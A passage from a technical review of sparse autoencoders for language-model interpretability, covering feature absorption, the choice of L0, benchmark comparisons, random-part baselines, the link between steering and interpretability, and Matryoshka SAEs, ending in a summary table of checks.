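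Controlling L0 directly doesn't prevent absorption. In the example, absorption lowered L0 from 0.12 to 0.10. In a TopK SAE, it frees one of the $k$ places for another latent, which can improve the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when an L0 penalty favours a related fault, in which one latent for the parent replaces the latents for its children. Suppose that $k$ children of the same parent are present, and each differs from the parent's direction by a component of length $\alpha$. If these components are at right angles, a latent for each child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. A single latent for the parent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

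$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, this threshold is 0.5 with two children and 0.31 with five. The formula predicted where the change occurred to within 15% in all 30 synthetic-data settings. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the children lose their latents. In the earlier example, the parent's latent lost some of its inputs.

### When L0 is too low

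Setting L0 directly also means choosing its value. Researchers had usually treated the choice as a trade-off, in which a lower L0 makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that L0 also determines whether the latents are right.

They generated artificial data with 50 known features, an average of 11 of which were present in each input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents were right and others mixed several features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

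At an L0 of 5, an SAE with the correct dictionary must leave about six features out of a typical reconstruction. An SAE can reconstruct better if each dictionary vector also contains a little of the features that tend to occur with its own feature, and a negative amount of those that tend not to. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Someone who compared the two on reconstruction at equal sparsity, as most papers do, would have rejected the correct SAE.

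The low L0 caused this, not a failure of optimisation. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, they started training at the correct solution with L0 set to 1.8, and training moved away from it. They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error when L0 is below its true value. Starting with too low an L0 had a lasting effect. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

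Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for it indirectly, using the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary vectors. The vectors become more alike if many of them contain parts of the same features. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on two language models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best around that value. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

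The evidence for language models is weaker than for the artificial data. In one of the two models, the average stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so it could rule out a very low L0 but not identify the best one. A single L0 also may not suit every latent, because at an L0 of 750 some seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

Other studies report lower numbers. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling task, SAEs had the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the model's earlier layers and 50 to 100 in its later ones. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between the measures in SAEBench. They found that a lower L0 often made latents easier for people to understand, while a higher one reduced absorption and made it easier to change one fact without disturbing others. The best L0 therefore seems to depend on what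 the SAE is for.

### Better reconstruction with worse latents

Researchers usually compare new SAE designs by plotting reconstruction accuracy against L0, and they prefer the design with the better curve. Karvonen and colleagues give a simple reason to distrust this plot. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store a separate vector for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing.

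They compared seven designs. With an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the most accurate reconstructions, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated and Matryoshka SAEs, then a variant called p-annealing, and finally the original design with an L1 penalty. The order on other measures was different:

- Matryoshka SAEs, only fifth in reconstruction, did best on five of the eight measures at the usual values of L0, including absorption and sparse probing.
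- P-annealing had less absorption than gated SAEs, though its reconstructions were worse.
- The original design did best of all at probing with a single latent, but only with a large dictionary and an L0 above 200.

Two of the five measures that favoured Matryoshka SAEs, SCR and TPP, later failed Chanin's audit. The absorption result doesn't depend on them.

Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved both reconstruction and the automated interpretability score. It also worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. One would expect this when a proxy is optimised harder, since a larger dictionary has room for more child features that can absorb their parents.

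### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an SAE's score depends on what it has learned. They first trained four SAE designs, with the correct L0 and dictionary size, on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features present on average.

A feature counted as found if some dictionary vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, while TopK found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

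For real language models, where the features are unknown, they trained SAEs with a random part that could not change:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary vectors stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each dictionary vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Frozen encoder: each latent responds to a random direction, and only its threshold and dictionary vector can change.

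The table gives results averaged over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. Korznikov and colleagues drew the random vectors in two ways, and each row uses the one they chose for their main comparison.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
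| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

They conclude that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. The frozen decoder came closest in probing and the soft-frozen decoder in RAVEL, but no single baseline was close on every measure. Across two language models and three layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With three seeds, some real differences may not have reached significance in the remaining comparisons.

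The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature at right angles to it. The typical similarity for a random vector in this model's 2,304 dimensions is about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about the features, and its encoder can learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits similarity to such a feature to 0.31, the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

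The frozen encoder is a stricter test of whether a latent recognises the right inputs, because training can't change the direction each latent responds to. Its single-latent probing accuracy was 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Random directions therefore provided about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With more than 73,000 latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. Automated interpretability scores distinguished the frozen encoder more clearly. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

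So an SAE does learn something from training, but a probing score of 0.69 or an interpretability score of 0.88 is not enough to show that its dictionary vectors are the model's features. The results also suggest why a falling loss is such weak evidence that they are. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its dictionary vectors had hardly moved from their random starting points.

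### Probing and steering

The claimed benefits need separate tests. One claimed benefit is that latents should make it easier to detect a concept in a model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), the source of the sae-probes benchmark, found that SAEs did worse than supervised baselines. Karvonen and colleagues also say that baselines beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

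This is evidence against the benefit, but not necessarily against the target property. A probe trained directly on the activations can use labels to find the best direction for one concept. An SAE learns its directions without labels and discards part of the activations, so it could do worse than the probe even if its latents were perfectly meaningful.

Steering is closer to what the target property should make possible. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six values of L0. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score. To measure steering, they added a latent's dictionary vector to the model's activations while it generated text. Another language model then gave the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction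 and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and zero if any rating is zero.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores, measured with Kendall's coefficient, was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of SAEs that the two scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. At 0.30, the two scores gave the same order for about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

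Some of this agreement may come from L0, which can affect both scores. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared SAEs with similar values of L0:

| L0 | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

The average is 0.17, with a confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.36, which includes zero. Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so the individual values are rough, but the link appears stronger in sparser SAEs.

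They then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering with these worked 53% better than with latents chosen by the best earlier method, but steering performance no longer correlated with interpretability. A researcher who wants to steer a model should therefore choose latents by their effect on its output, and shouldn't expect a more interpretable SAE to have better ones.

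### The case for sparsity

Sparsity can still be useful. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, raising L0 from 11 to 18 made latents worse, so a limit on L0 was necessary for learning the right features. BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B also became worse at sparse probing when L0 was very high. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, TopK, the design with the strictest limit, recovered the most features. But they found no such advantage for TopK on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

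There is also a mathematical reason to expect sparsity to help. Many different sums of dictionary vectors can produce the same activation vector, and a limit on L0 rules most of them out. Donoho and Elad proved that if no two dictionary vectors have an absolute cosine similarity above $\mu$, then any sum of fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ of them is the unique sparsest way to produce its result. For $\mu = 0.1$, this covers up to five active latents. SAEs use far more in practice, although larger sums may also be unique. The theorem assumes a fixed dictionary, so it doesn't rule out absorption, which makes the activations sparser by changing the dictionary.

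Matryoshka SAEs change the objective to discourage absorption. They train several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first few latents have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. Suppose the smallest group contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for *short*. If the S latent does not activate on *short*, nothing else in the group can supply the missing direction, and the group's squared error on that input rises from 1 to 2. Over all inputs, this adds 0.02 to the loss. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by only about 0.002 at $\lambda = 0.2$, so it now increases the total loss.

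This matches SAEBench's finding that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption. Their other advantages are less certain. At an L0 above 200 they were often no better than other designs, and their lead in SCR did not appear in a smaller language model. Studies with known features also gave conflicting results. Matryoshka SAEs did well in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench, but they came last when Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs on the same benchmark. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka SAEs averaged a best cosine similarity to the true features of 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK. The two studies used different training settings and measures of recovery, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

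A researcher could instead add the sparsity term to the language model's own training. An SAE can only describe activations that already exist, but a model trained with the penalty could rearrange its activations so that fewer units are active and each has a clearer meaning. The results of Bricken and colleagues are discouraging, because even in their models with only one active unit, the units did not have single meanings. A unit for *short* could still absorb "starts with S", and the model could lower an L1 penalty by rescaling, as an SAE with unconstrained vectors can. The comparison with $\lambda = 0$ would have to include how accurately the model predicts text, because the penalty can damage the language model itself.

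### The result of each check

| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what the loss rewards | Shrinkage and absorption both lower it | A low loss doesn't imply one feature per latent |
| Measure the intended quantity | L1 can fall while L0 stays the same; TopK and JumpReLU control L0 directly | Largely solved, if L0 is measured on held-out text |
| Measure the target property | Absorption in every language model SAE tested; three of four designs found under 10% of known features when some were rare | The property holds only in part |
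| Test the measures | SCR and TPP failed an audit; probing and automated interpretability ignore the dictionary vectors | No single score is enough |
| Compare with random parts | Trained SAEs usually do better, but sometimes only slightly | Report a random baseline with every score |
| Vary the sparsity | Features mix when L0 is too low or too high, and the best value depends on the measure | Sparsity helps up to a point |
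| Test the claimed benefit | Interpretability has a rank correlation of 0.30 with steering, and 0.17 at similar L0 | Weak evidence of a benefit |
| Optimise harder | Larger dictionaries improve reconstruction but increase absorption, least of all in Matryoshka SAEs | Don't choose an SAE by its loss alone |
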